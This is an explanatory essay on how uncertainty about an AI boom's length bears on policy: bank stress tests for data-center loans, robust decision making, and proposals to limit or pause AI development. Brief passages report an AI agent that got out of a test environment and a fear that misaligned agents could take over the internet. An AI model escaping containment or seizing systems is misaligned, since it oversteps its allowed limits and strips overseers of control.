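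A bank stress test for an AI crash could add defaults on data-center loans. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital, must keep at least $5 billion, and would lose $4 billion in the usual scenario. It passes with $6 billion left. But it has also lent $15 billion to data-center projects. If a third of those loans default and the bank recovers 40 cents on the dollar, it loses another $3 billion. That leaves it with $3 billion, so it fails the test. The regulator can act on this result without knowing when a crash would come.

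Tests like this would cover some of what Furman's simulation of an AI bust leaves out, such as bankrupt borrowers and frightened lenders. But a test of banks alone would miss a lot, because investment firms and insurers also finance data centers. Some of them borrow from banks, so regulators would have to trace those debts to see where the losses would end up.

Regulators would also need more than one scenario. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism. For AI, regulators could use the different endings that EconoFact describes. One test could assume that the technology disappoints and customers leave, and another that customers stay but competition destroys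 the developers' profits. Cloud companies would suffer in the first, but some could do fairly well in the second.

A household can test its finances the same way. Someone who works for an AI company and keeps their savings in AI shares could lose their job and their savings in the same month. They can reduce that risk without knowing which month it will be.

### Robust plans and expected value

In these examples, the best plan was the one with the lowest expected cost, and calculating that requires probabilities. Robust decision making is an alternative for people who don't trust the probabilities. Planners test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and prefer options that work acceptably in most of those futures.

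Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of this for AI crises. They considered four kinds of threat: concentration of power, loss of control, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each, they collected scenarios covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then rated how well various government powers would work in each scenario, and ranked the powers under several decision rules. One rule was based on how often a power would help without serious side effects, and another used only the worst scenarios.

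Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only powers able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while restricting the use of a model met it in 32%. If the general pattern holds, a government could start on the top priorities before it agrees on how likely each threat is or how much risk to accept. But the researchers rated only 13 of 65 powers, at most twice each, and they say the specific ranking is tentative.

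The method also doesn't avoid probabilities completely. If planners count the share of scenarios in which a power helps, they give every scenario the same weight, so adding five scenarios about cyberattacks makes powers against cyberattacks look more useful. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some bias may be unavoidable and try to make it visible by choosing the features in advance.

Expected value and some robust rules give different answers when the danger is unlikely. One such rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. If the government builds the hospital safeguard and never needs it, its regret is the cost of 1. If it waits and the attack comes between years 3 and 6, it loses 20 that it could have prevented for 1, a regret of 19. Minimax regret therefore favors building at any probability of attack above zero. Expected value also favors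 building at 25%, but may favor waiting at 2%.

Forecasters can often defend a wide range of probabilities when they can't defend a single number, so a sensible compromise is to use a range. If informed people put the chance of an attack in those three years anywhere between 10% and 40%, the whole range is above the 5% break-even point and the government should build. If their range is 1% to 10%, the decision depends on who is right, and the government should look for a cheap first stage or more evidence.

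### What current proposals assume about timing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the central problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may produce useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. It considers a slowdown, continued progress at the current pace and a sharp acceleration all plausible by 2030. The dilemma therefore doesn't depend on a forecast of how long the boom will last, though it would become less serious if capability growth slowed enough for the evidence to catch up.

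Kapoor and colleagues want societies to become resilient enough to withstand AI harms that other safeguards fail to prevent. They expect AI to improve quickly but think people and organizations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. They accept that slowing change can give societies more time, but object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake.

Much of this work would be useful whenever the boom ended. A hospital that can operate without its computers is better prepared for an AI attack in 2028 or 2038, or for an ordinary power cut. But the plan to reform institutions needs time, and a ten-year reform could come too late if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and want early warnings of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

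OpenAI has proposed limits tied to measured capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

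This proposal depends less on forecasting than an ordinary trigger does. If development stops at the limit until the safeguards are ready, forecasters don't have to predict how fast AI would have improved in the meantime. But nobody can say how long the stop would last, and a company that ignored the limit could overtake the rest. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models when an AI agent got out of a test environment in September, and that this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's proposal doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

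Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he was eager to work on shared measures, but that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Past models support the first objection, since a limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 as equals. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed combining loss with other measurements, which would help if companies could agree on which ones to use.

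Amodei's case for slowing down depends more directly on timing. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how dangerous AI might behave. In his view, they can learn a lot now, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This option-value argument doesn't require a precise date. But in September 2026 he also worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a group of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If the danger is ten years away, a slowdown could still produce useful research, but there would be much less reason to hurry.

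*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI improves itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. His objection is about who has the power to decide, so it doesn't depend on how long the boom lasts.

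Other people want to pause or stop development. An open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not inevitable and proposes a way to prevent anyone from building it. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian governments could build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

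The length of a pause in AI development determines how much its supporters need to know about timing. A six-month pause is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems similar to the dangerous ones. Someone who wants to stop development until developers can show that AGI would be safe doesn't need a date, but must believe the danger is serious enough to justify a delay that could last decades.

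People who oppose a pause because they expect a crash to slow AI soon anyway rely more than anyone else on a forecast of how long the boom will last. Their argument requires the crash to come before dangerous models do and to cut spending on computing power enough to delay those models.
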